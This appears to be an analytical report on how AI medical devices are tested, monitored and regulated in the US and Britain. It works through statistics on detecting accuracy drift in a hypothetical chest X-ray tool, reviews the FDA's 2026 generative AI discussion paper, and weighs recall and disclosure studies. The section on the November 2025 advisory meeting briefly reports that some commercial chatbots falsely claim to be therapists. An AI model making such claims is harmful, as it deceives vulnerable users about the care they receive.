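A plan can require the company to retrain the tool when its accuracy falls, but somebody has to notice the fall. Even if the tool works exactly as it did in the test, the share of its flags that are correct drops from 69% in the test set to about 16% in routine use (18 of every 116 flags), because the condition is rarer there. Radiologists who see more wrong flags might therefore conclude that the tool has deteriorated when it hasn't.

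The share of flags that are right barely changes when the tool gets worse. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would flag 16 collapsed lungs per 1,000 images instead of 18, and 16 of its 114 flags would be right, or 14%. Staff on a busy ward would probably not notice a drop from 16% to 14%. If the number of patients with the condition also rose from 20 to 23 per 1,000, the share would be back at 16%.

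To detect the fall reliably, the hospital has to collect confirmed cases and count how many the tool flagged. The standard formula for the number of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, is:

[(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 86

If 20 in every 1,000 images show a collapsed lung, collecting 86 cases takes about 4,300 images. By then the tool would have missed about 17 of them instead of nine.

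Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the original 90% as exact. The makers estimated it from 200 cases, so it could easily have been 87% or 93%. Allowing for that uncertainty, the hospital would need about 200 new cases, or 10,000 images. A smaller fall takes longer to find. If the original 90% is again treated as exact, detecting a drop to 85% would take about 316 cases, or 15,800 images.

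Someone also has to check every image without seeing the tool's answer. If radiologists look less carefully at images the tool has passed, they will tend to miss the same cases it missed, and the tool will appear better than it is. Checking only a sample of the unflagged images saves time but loses most of the information. Of the 4,300 images, about 3,800 would be unflagged. Radiologists who rechecked a quarter of those would expect to find about two missed cases if the tool was fine and four if it had got worse, which is too small a difference to act on.

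Some faults are much easier to spot. Suppose a new X-ray machine made the tool flag healthy patients twice as often, so that its specificity fell from 90% to 80%. The share of images it flagged would rise from about 12% to 21%. A computer could count the flags without a radiologist and would have a good chance of detecting the change within about 100 images. Counting flags is easy and worth doing, but it would hardly ever reveal that a tool had started to miss patients, which is the more dangerous fault when the condition is a collapsed lung.

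### What the law requires after sale

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, along with malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. They generally have 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

These rules work best when a device visibly breaks. If the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist finds it, there is no injury to report. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may well record an ordinary diagnostic error and never connect it with the software. The FDA recognises this problem, and its questions about change plans include how the company will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events.

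The FDA also asks companies with change plans whether they will monitor the device's real-world performance and, if not, why. According to the January 2025 draft, a company with a locked model and no change plan can generally get a 510(k) without a monitoring plan. But a locked model's performance drifts too, so companies that never update their products may face the fewest questions about how well they work.

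Britain's duties are more general. Its new surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025 as Part 4A of the 2002 Regulations, according to *Medical devices post-market surveillance requirements* (2025). They also cover Class I and CE-marked devices, so they apply to both versions of the X-ray tool. The government's *Implementation of the future regulations* explains that manufacturers must run a surveillance system with defined methods for collecting data, report serious incidents, consider corrective action to prevent more of them, and review their data periodically. The MHRA has also shortened the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. BSI's *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force* describes the aim as more proactive monitoring.

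This duty suits AI better than waiting for accidents, because it requires manufacturers to look for problems. But the rules cover everything from bandages to pacemakers and don't specify how far a model's accuracy may fall before its maker must act. The X-ray tool's makers could meet much of the duty by reviewing complaints, which would rarely reveal patients that hospitals don't know they have missed.

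On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and how to detect and correct changes in it, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Participants at a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisory committee had discussed the same subject, according to an FDA bulletin. The FDA's questions covered performance measures, evaluation methods, sources of data, what should trigger a response, and how users interact with the device, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

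A year later, the FDA does not appear to have issued guidance based on the answers. The FDA (2026) raised monitoring again in an August 2026 discussion paper, this time for generative AI devices. Finalising the January 2025 draft is now among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, and the final version could include some of what it learned.

### Who does the monitoring, and who pays

In both countries the law puts most of the duty to monitor a device on the manufacturer, but the manufacturer usually doesn't have the evidence it needs. The hospital holds the X-rays and the later records that show who had a collapsed lung, and it may not be free to share them. The manufacturer also has little incentive to ask for them, since a thorough search for missed cases would give it more incidents to report and perhaps a product to withdraw.

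The hospital's own staff therefore have to do much of the work, or at least supply the data. At two minutes an image, an independent check of 4,300 X-rays would take a radiologist about 143 hours, or almost four weeks of full-time work, for one tool and one round of monitoring. Neither country's device law funds that time, so the hospital pays for it unless the contract provides otherwise. Many hospitals buy such tools because their radiologists are already short of time.

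A manufacturer could spread the work by pooling results. If 20 hospitals each spent about seven hours checking 215 images, they would reach 4,300 between them. Pooling would reveal a fault that affected every hospital, such as a bad update, but would probably miss a local one. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 80% at one hospital and stayed at 90% at the other 19, the pooled figure would be 89.5%. If sensitivity fell because that hospital had changed when it X-rays its patients, the hospital would have to find the problem itself.

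NICE's voluntary evidence framework gives NHS buyers a reason to agree with the company on how to divide the work. Staged authorisation, if the MHRA adopts it, would require close supervision at first, but someone would still have to pay the radiologists. A hospital buying the X-ray tool today would do well to specify in the contract who checks the images, how many they check, how often, and how far sensitivity must fall before the company has to act.

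## Generative AI and the FDA's competency proposal

The X-ray tool is hard to monitor even though its output is a simple yes or no. If its makers rebuilt it to write a radiology report on each image, they would struggle even to define a correct answer. Such products use generative AI, which the FDA defines as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to generate new content, such as text, images or audio (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

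### Why open-ended text is harder to test

A language model can write a different report each time it reads the same X-ray. Suppose two report-writing tools are tested on 200 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and each tool mentions it in 180 reports. One tool always misses the same 20, while the other mentions each collapsed lung in nine runs out of ten, so two of its runs would disagree on about 36 images. A single run of the test can't distinguish the tools. Running the consistent tool again wouldn't catch any more collapsed lungs, but a hospital could run the inconsistent tool twice, keep any mention of a collapsed lung and catch about 99% of them, with more false alarms.

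An X-ray also has no single correct report. One radiologist might write "small left pneumothorax" and another might describe a possible small collapse and suggest a repeat X-ray, and both could be acceptable. If the makers only searched each report for the word "pneumothorax", they would count a report as a success even if it put the collapse on the wrong side or invented a broken rib. Experts therefore have to judge whole reports, and they can disagree.

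Users can also go beyond a product's intended purpose. If the tool answers questions, a radiologist might ask it about a drug dose, even though its makers never tested it for that. Eglovitch reports that the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual method of testing a representative sample.

The last problem is that the device maker often builds on another company's foundation model. The supplier may change the model without asking, and the device maker may not know what data the supplier trained it on. If the device maker's test images came from a public collection, it may not even know whether the supplier trained the model on them.

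### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. The FDA appears not to have authorised one by early December.

That answer depends on what counts as a generative AI device. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps patients adjust their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. The company calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe. The FDA also cleared a change control plan for the app. Patients talk to a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the department's answer makes sense if it counts only devices whose medical output comes from a generative model. The conversation can still affect safety, because if a model recorded a blood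 glucose reading of 250 as 150, the algorithm would use the wrong number to calculate the dose.

DeepHealth's chest X-ray software is a different borderline case, since it relies on a foundation model but marks abnormalities instead of writing about them.

Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the report. Both features have the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with reviewers but does not let it sell the product. The FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent (MedTech Dive).

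### The discussion paper and its two axes of risk

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024 on generative AI devices. MedTech Dive notes that it met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Speakers at the second meeting worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and one researcher pointed out that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

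On 18 August 2026 the FDA followed these meetings with a discussion paper containing 26 questions. According to the FDA web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA also left open whether existing law allows what the paper describes.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, which runs through four stages:

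- giving information, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- directing action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care
- taking action under a clinician's supervision
- taking action autonomously

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. When the AI only gives advice, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk. When it acts autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

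The FDA would look at what an output does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive, and a long conversation could shift from giving information to giving instructions. Sending too many people to hospital would also count as a harm, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains.

One of the two report-writing versions of the X-ray tool drafts a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. The draft gives information if it only describes the image, but directs action if it adds "recommend urgent chest drain". The consequences of an error are severe in either case, because a missed collapsed lung can kill.

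The unreviewed version sends its report straight to the emergency doctor. Because a radiologist normally issues reports, this looks like autonomous action with severe consequences, the highest-risk category in the grid. But its makers could argue that it only directs action, since the emergency doctor still decides whether to insert a drain. The FDA's four stages do not make clear which classification applies.

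The unreviewed version would pass on every mistake. If it were as accurate as the original tool, about five in six of its reports of a collapsed lung would be wrong, which no hospital would tolerate. The drafting version is safer only while radiologists keep reading the images carefully, which they may do less as they come to trust the drafts.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA calls its idea for premarket testing "competency-based" because it borrows from the way doctors qualify. Medical students take exams and then practise under supervision, without being tested on every patient they might meet. The company making a generative device would first test it on benchmarks, which are standard tests away from patients, and then carry out "clinical confirmation" in realistic conditions. It would test the finished product as users will see it, not the foundation model alone.

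Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarks might cover: three on safety, four on clinical proficiency, two on how well results generalise, and one on agents. A company would choose those that fit its product. The table gives invented tests for the drafting version of the X-ray tool.

| Element | A possible test for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does the report put a collapsed lung first, or bury it under minor findings? |
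| Staying within scope | Does the tool decline to suggest a drug dose, but still describe a poor image? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it say so when a skin fold could be mistaken for a collapsed lung? |
| Measuring | Is the stated width of the air gap close to the experts' figure? |
| Repeatability | Do ten runs on the same image agree about the collapsed lung? |
| Subgroups | Is it as accurate on portable machines as on others? |

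The company would fix its methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The people who score the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA would expect the same independence if a language model did the scoring.

Innolitics, a consultancy that builds and submits AI devices, has long argued for such automated judges. Experts could grade 1,000 reports, for example, and a language model trained on their grades could handle the next 9,000. But even a small error rate in the judge can badly distort the result. If 2% of the 9,000 reports contain a serious mistake and the judge classifies 95% of both good and bad reports correctly, it would catch 171 of the 180 bad reports but wrongly flag 441 good ones, giving a measured error rate of 6.8% instead of 2%. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how often the judge is wrong,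 which is a good reason to keep some reports for human experts to grade.

The FDA says problems with public benchmarks include contamination (the model has already seen the questions), saturation (most models score near the top) and questions that don't represent real patients.

For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches of increasing rigour:

1. running the device on stored data from real patients
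2. shadow deployment, in which it works alongside clinicians who don't see its output
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every product would need the last of these. Shadow deployment would suit the X-ray tool, because a hospital could compare each hidden draft with the report the radiologist signed.

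DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a "median clinician". The choice can change how good a device appears. Suppose a panel identifies 200 collapsed lungs, and five radiologists working alone find 168, 175, 180, 187 and 194 of them. A tool that found 180 would match the median radiologist but miss 20 cases that the panel caught. Its makers could say either that it performs at the level of a typical specialist or that it misses one case in ten.

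Sample size is another difficulty, and the FDA asks for advice on it. If experts read 1,000 reports and find no dangerous fabrications, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need to read about 30,000 reports without finding one. This much reading is probably why automated judges appeal to developers.

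### Monitoring and the foundation model's supplier

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This resembles the staged authorisation that the British government is exploring. After sale, a company might repeat its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and look for drift. Software agents might do some of the monitoring, although someone would have to evaluate them too.

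Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study measures only one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of engineering, but its argument has some merit. However, patients bear the risk until monitoring finds the problem. Even with the original X-ray tool, a hospital would need thousands of routine images to detect a serious fall in sensitivity, and free text is harder to check than flags.

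Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered to let data collected after a device goes on sale fill gaps in the data collected before, although it has been reluctant to do so in practice. The FDA did something similar for ProScan, the capsule endoscopy software, but only after seeing favourable results from a clinical study.

Monitoring also has to catch changes made by the model's supplier. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night. If an update lowered the X-ray tool's sensitivity to 80%, its score on the 200 stored cases would fall from 180 to about 160 by the next morning, far sooner than the drop could be detected from new patients. But the test would not detect a change in the hospital, because the stored images stay the same.

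The FDA also asks whether suppliers could give it information directly, through a voluntary "device master file". The file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for subgroups and a promise to notify users of updates. The FDA would keep it confidential, and a device maker could refer to it with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company (MedTech Dive).

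A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The bigger problem is that suppliers have little incentive to disclose, as the FDA recognises. Innolitics thinks they might do it to attract medical customers, which is plausible for suppliers that want this market, but others could stay out. Whatever the FDA decides, the makers of the X-ray tool would be wise to get a contract that requires the supplier to keep their version of the model fixed and give notice of any change.

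### Agents

An agent is a generative system that plans and carries out several steps, often with other software. An agentic X-ray tool might fetch the image, compare it with an older one, write the report, send it to the right doctor and book a follow-up scan. If each of these five steps worked 98% of the time, and the failures were independent, the whole sequence would work only about 90% of the time, so testing each step separately could make the tool look more reliable than it is.

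The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents. Agents that coordinate care or handle paperwork may not be devices, but an agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action could be. The FDA's benchmark element for agents covers whether they detect when a tool has failed and whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible, such as sending a patient home.

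### Objections to the proposal

Lenz's most important criticism is that the FDA starts too late in the process. Under the quality system rules, a company first writes down what its device must do, then bases its pass marks on those requirements. The FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for a product whose output varies and whose uses are open-ended.

The objection seems right, even though this is an early paper meant to raise questions. Makers can already write some requirements, such as that a draft report "shall mention every collapsed lung wider than two centimetres in at least 19 of 20 runs", and they can set pass marks by comparing the device with clinicians. But these methods cover only the failures that makers have thought of. A company can't easily write a requirement about every false statement a report might contain, and the new international standard on machine-learning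 risk excludes generative AI.

Lenz also argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names, which could confuse companies that already document both. She accepts that the methods are reasonable and have precedents. The new names would matter less if the FDA developed shared benchmarks, because reviewers could then compare products on the same test, which they could not do with ProScan and Deep Capsule.

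Lenz thinks the ideas about design and testing before sale fit existing processes, but the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The FDA can already write monitoring into the special controls for a type of device, so any gap in its powers is smaller than this suggests and would matter most for a 510(k) product whose type has no such control.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also leaves open which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, and how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The makers of the unreviewed X-ray tool could place it in the riskiest corner of the grid and still not know whether to plan a shadow deployment or a randomised trial.

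### How the comments divide

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This is reasonable for faults in the model, but it works less well for problems local to a hospital, since the hospital holds the records that would reveal them.

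The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid's two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise place similar products differently. The two readings of the unreviewed X-ray tool suggest that this concern is justified. The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around them.

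The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It also objects to treating products as riskier merely because patients use them. The FDA is considering this because patients often can't check the output. The FDA could address both its own concern and the Chamber's objection by looking at who, if anyone, reviews an answer before the patient acts on it.

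Opinions outside the FDA's docket are similarly divided. After the 2024 committee meeting, the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). AdvaMed later opposed universal monitoring requirements when the FDA asked about measuring AI performance in real use (MedTech Dive). By contrast, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring and said current standards were too loose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health.

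Companies differ over how much they need guidance. Aidoc's chief executive called it helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's chief executive thought FDA leadership was important to avoid a patchwork of rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many developers were sticking to products that avoid device regulation until the FDA explains what it wants, because nobody wants to be "the guinea pig" (MedTech Dive).

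FDA and MHRA officials discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI at The MedTech Conference in Boston in October 2026, as RAPS reports in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Draft guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, but Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to publish the main guidance. During those years, companies learned from individual decisions what the agency would accept. The first change control plans, for example, appeared in 2020, before Congress had written them into law.

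## What follows from having no settled development standard

A company can build the X-ray tool, sell it and retrain it without any final document that fixes how many cases its test needed. The argument that this does harm rests on four claims:

1. Authorised devices often lack good public evidence.
2. Devices with weak evidence do worse in use.
3. A settled development standard would have prevented this.
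4. The benefits of the standard would exceed its costs.

Researchers have recorded what evidence companies disclose and which products they recall, but nobody has measured the effect of a development standard, because neither country has had one.

### What companies disclose

Most of the research is American, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023. More than half (368) omitted the sample size, 564 omitted the number of sites, and only 166 reported sensitivity. Where companies gave figures, the median sample was 300 and the median number of sites was four.

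A sample of 300 patients is small for testing a tool that detects disease. If only 60 of them had a collapsed lung, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 90% would run from about 80% to 95%.

A gap in a summary doesn't prove that the company skipped the test, because FDA staff read the full application and the public sees only part of it. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and a statement that no study had been done for 218 (24%). For the other 180 (20%), the documents didn't show whether there had been a study.

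The 218 devices without a clinical study are the clearest sign of a gap, though some of them, such as simple measuring software, may not have needed one. Some of the 505 devices with a study also raise concerns. For 259 of them, the documents did not describe the study's design. Another 193 studies used existing data, 41 followed patients forward without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials. Information by sex was available for only 145 of the 505 devices, and by age for only 117.

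Disclosure seems to be improving. Lin and colleagues found demographic details in only 31 of their 691 summaries (4.5%), most of which date from before 2021. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and 26 of their summaries (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. The two teams may have counted differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

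Evidence that devices improve patients' health is much rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, 12 to peer-reviewed publications and three to results on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

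The first two figures are probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's pages and then searched for publications from those trials, so they would have missed any trial that the pages did not link to, along with its publications. Lin and colleagues searched by product and company name instead, and found peer-reviewed research on 272 devices out of a much smaller total. The scarcity of reported patient outcomes is more believable, because Lin and colleagues also found them in only three summaries. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor.

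A development standard would also not necessarily require a trial of patient outcomes. The X-ray tool could meet strict rules on test hospitals and labelling without anyone showing that patients live longer when clinicians use it.

Europe has no public list dedicated to AI devices with a CE mark, as Windecker and colleagues point out, so researchers there have to start from published studies. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products, drawn from PubMed and a register of health AI. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 also reported the product's accuracy for those groups.

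In the other 315 studies, the researchers recorded at least one of these characteristics but did not publish results for it. Some may never have done the analysis, and others may have thought their groups were too small for a reliable result. Either way, a hospital with many older patients would learn little from these studies about its own wards.

Even this much information may not exist for a product that its maker has put in Class I in Britain, because the company does not have to publish its test. The claim that public evidence is often poor is therefore well supported for the United States. It is likely true for Britain too, but harder to measure there.

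### Recalls and evidence

Researchers have mostly used recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, to study whether weak evidence leads to worse results. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

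Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. For a device that would otherwise have a 3% chance of recall, that means a chance of about 8%.

The association is clear, but other differences between the devices could explain it. The same analysis found a stronger link with ownership. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and those companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units and so hear about more faults. They also make many of the scanners and other machines that contain AI, and these can have hardware faults as well as software faults.

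Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took hardware into account in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They measured the time from authorisation to recall for the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues used.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents report a clinical study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
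| Public documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Public documents do not settle it | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

In the first two rows, the recall rate is two thirds lower for devices with a clinical study, but the last two rows show that the share of hardware in each group could explain the whole gap. If clinical studies made no difference, and hardware made up 5% of the devices with a study and 57% of those without one, the recall rates would still be 2.6% and 7.8%.

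The real mix is probably less extreme, because a much smaller association remained after Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other features. After this adjustment, devices whose documents did not make clear whether a study had been done had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above one, a looser test than usual.

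Lin and colleagues give an example of a reason for recall for each of the 40 recalled devices in their study, and only one mentions a product with low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. Other examples include poor battery life, a cracked probe handle and grease that left marks on head scans. Software caused three quarters of the recalls, but often through faults such as flipping an image or bringing up another patient's scan. Testing the model at more hospitals might have caught the low sensitivity, but it would not have fixed the poor battery life.

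Recall counts can also understate harm, because hospitals may never connect a missed diagnosis with the software. A company that tests badly and never checks its product again could have no recalls. The 489 adverse events that Lin and colleagues found, including 30 injuries and one death, can understate harm too, because somebody had to notice and report each one.

A better method is to measure a product on ordinary patients and compare the result with its maker's claims. The best-known product to fail such a test is Epic's sepsis model, which more than half of US hospitals had. In an evaluation cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. But the FDA had not authorised the model, so its failure is evidence of what can go wrong without outside review, and is only weak evidence about products the FDA has examined.

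So devices with weak evidence plausibly do worse, but recall data can't show this convincingly. Hospitals could provide stronger evidence by testing many authorised products on their own patients and publishing the results alongside the makers' figures.

### Would a standard have prevented the failures?

Without a standard, each developer sets its own pass mark. The makers of the X-ray tool could aim for a sensitivity of 80% and meet the target, while a competitor aimed for 90% and fell just short. The weaker product would look like a success, and the better one might never reach the market. A shared standard would remove the advantage of setting a low target, provided its pass mark was sensible.

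A settled standard might also improve the tests. In Lin's study, 127 summaries gave the number of test sites, and a quarter of those reported two or fewer, so those devices would have failed a rule requiring three. Another 564 summaries gave no number. A standard would at least have made those companies count their sites, and some might have found that they needed another hospital.

Lin's data provide a rough natural experiment, because the FDA made recommendations on transparency, safety and bias in 2021. The researchers compared 437 devices cleared before 2021 with 254 cleared from 2021 onwards. The share with an assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, and the share with test data online from 1.6% to 28.4%. However, the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. The researchers found no change in the balance between prospective and retrospective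 studies, or between controlled and observational ones.

After the FDA issued its advice, companies disclosed more about some subjects, but they don't appear to have run more rigorous studies. Opponents of a detailed standard can argue from this that non-binding advice already influences companies, while supporters can reply that only a firm requirement would change the studies themselves. The products also changed over those years, so the advice may not have caused either trend.

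One argument against an early standard is that it could keep poor methods in use. Windecker and colleagues warn that AI is advancing so quickly that development procedures can soon be outdated. They also doubt whether rules about procedure, without rules about outcomes, can ensure that patients benefit.

This is a strong objection to rules about how to build a model. If regulators had fixed a minimum number of labelled training images in 2018, they might now be preventing companies from using foundation models that need far fewer. The objection is weaker against rules about testing. Whatever kind of model a company uses, patients in the training data should stay out of the test data, and the pass mark should be based on the lower end of a confidence interval. Generative AI makes testing harder, but a standard could leave it out at first, as ISO's recent document on machine-learning risk does.

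Opponents also argue that device-specific review already works. An FDA reviewer can ask for more cases from one product and fewer from another, whereas a general standard might require the same from both. Lee and colleagues' estimate that about 92% of AI devices go five years without a recall gives this argument some support. But unnoticed errors don't lead to recalls, so a low recall rate can't show that review is catching weak models.

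The argument that device-specific review can make up for a missing standard is also weaker for Great Britain than for the United States, because in Great Britain it is possible that nobody outside the company would read the X-ray tool's test results.

A third argument is that drafts guide companies well enough. A developer can read the FDA's January 2025 draft and test at three hospitals without waiting for the final version. The recall studies can't show whether this works, because their data end in 2024, before the draft came out. Companies with experienced regulatory staff probably follow the draft, but a small firm might not know which parts the FDA's reviewers take seriously. An Approved Body in Britain has no particular reason to apply an American draft.

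The researchers who found these gaps mostly propose something other than a development standard. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Abulibdeh and colleagues want evidence standards that become stricter in stages. These measures would address the lack of clinical studies more directly than a development standard would. But somebody would still have to decide how much data is enough to keep a clearance, and a company could reasonably ask for that figure before starting its study.

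### Who would pay, and who would save

A standard could save hospitals a lot of repeated work. Suppose 50 hospitals bought the X-ray tool and each ran its own test because it did not trust the maker's. If three radiologists at each hospital each labelled the same 1,000 images, at two minutes an image, the labelling would take 100 hours per hospital and 5,000 hours in total. If the maker had instead used a standard test at several hospitals and published the results by type of X-ray machine, each buyer could do a much shorter check. Buyers would still need some local testing, because no outside test can cover every hospital's patients and equipment.

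A settled development standard could help or hurt small companies. They would no longer have to guess what a reviewer wants, which is probably harder for them than for a large firm that has made twenty applications. But any study the standard required would be a fixed cost. If it cost an extra £300,000, a company with 300 hospital customers could recover the money by charging each £1,000 more, while a company with ten would have to charge each £30,000 more. A badly designed standard might therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

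Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the same pressures as reasons companies don't run trials. Start-ups have short funding cycles, investors reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whatever its outcomes. These pressures suggest that voluntary advice won't produce much more evidence, and that mandatory trials would put some start-ups out of business, including some with good products.

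Patients also lose out when good products are delayed. Whether a development standard is worth the delay depends partly on how many products are bad, as a simple model with invented figures shows. Suppose every product stays in use for five years, and a good one helps as many patients each year as a bad one harms. A standard that blocked every bad product but delayed every good one by a year would prevent five years of harm from each bad product and lose one year of benefit from each good one. It would be worthwhile if more than one product in six was bad.

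A real standard would miss some bad products, which raises the threshold, and might delay good ones by less than a year, which lowers it. The model is mainly useful for identifying the missing number, the share of authorised AI devices that do more harm than good. Nobody knows that share, and it can't be worked out from any of the studies of summaries or recalls.

The benefit of a full standard for all AI devices is unproven, but a few cheap rules would be much easier to justify. It costs a careful company almost nothing to ensure that no patient appears in both the training and test data, or to publish how many cases and hospitals it used.

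### What the call for evidence can show

The National Commission asked for views on the British rules between 19 December 2025 and 2 February 2026 and received 761 responses. According to HTN, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient for safety and performance standards.

The 73% figure covers only the people who replied, and may not hold for doctors, patients or companies in general. People chose whether to reply, and those with a complaint probably had more reason to. A random sample of 761 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin would not account for who chose to take part. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) describes the results as respondents' views, not as conclusions about how well the system performs.

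The answers are more useful for comparing groups whose interests differ. On innovation, 77% of patients and the public thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals leaned towards calling it too loose, by 52% to 37%, and healthcare providers towards calling it too restrictive, by 48% to 38%.

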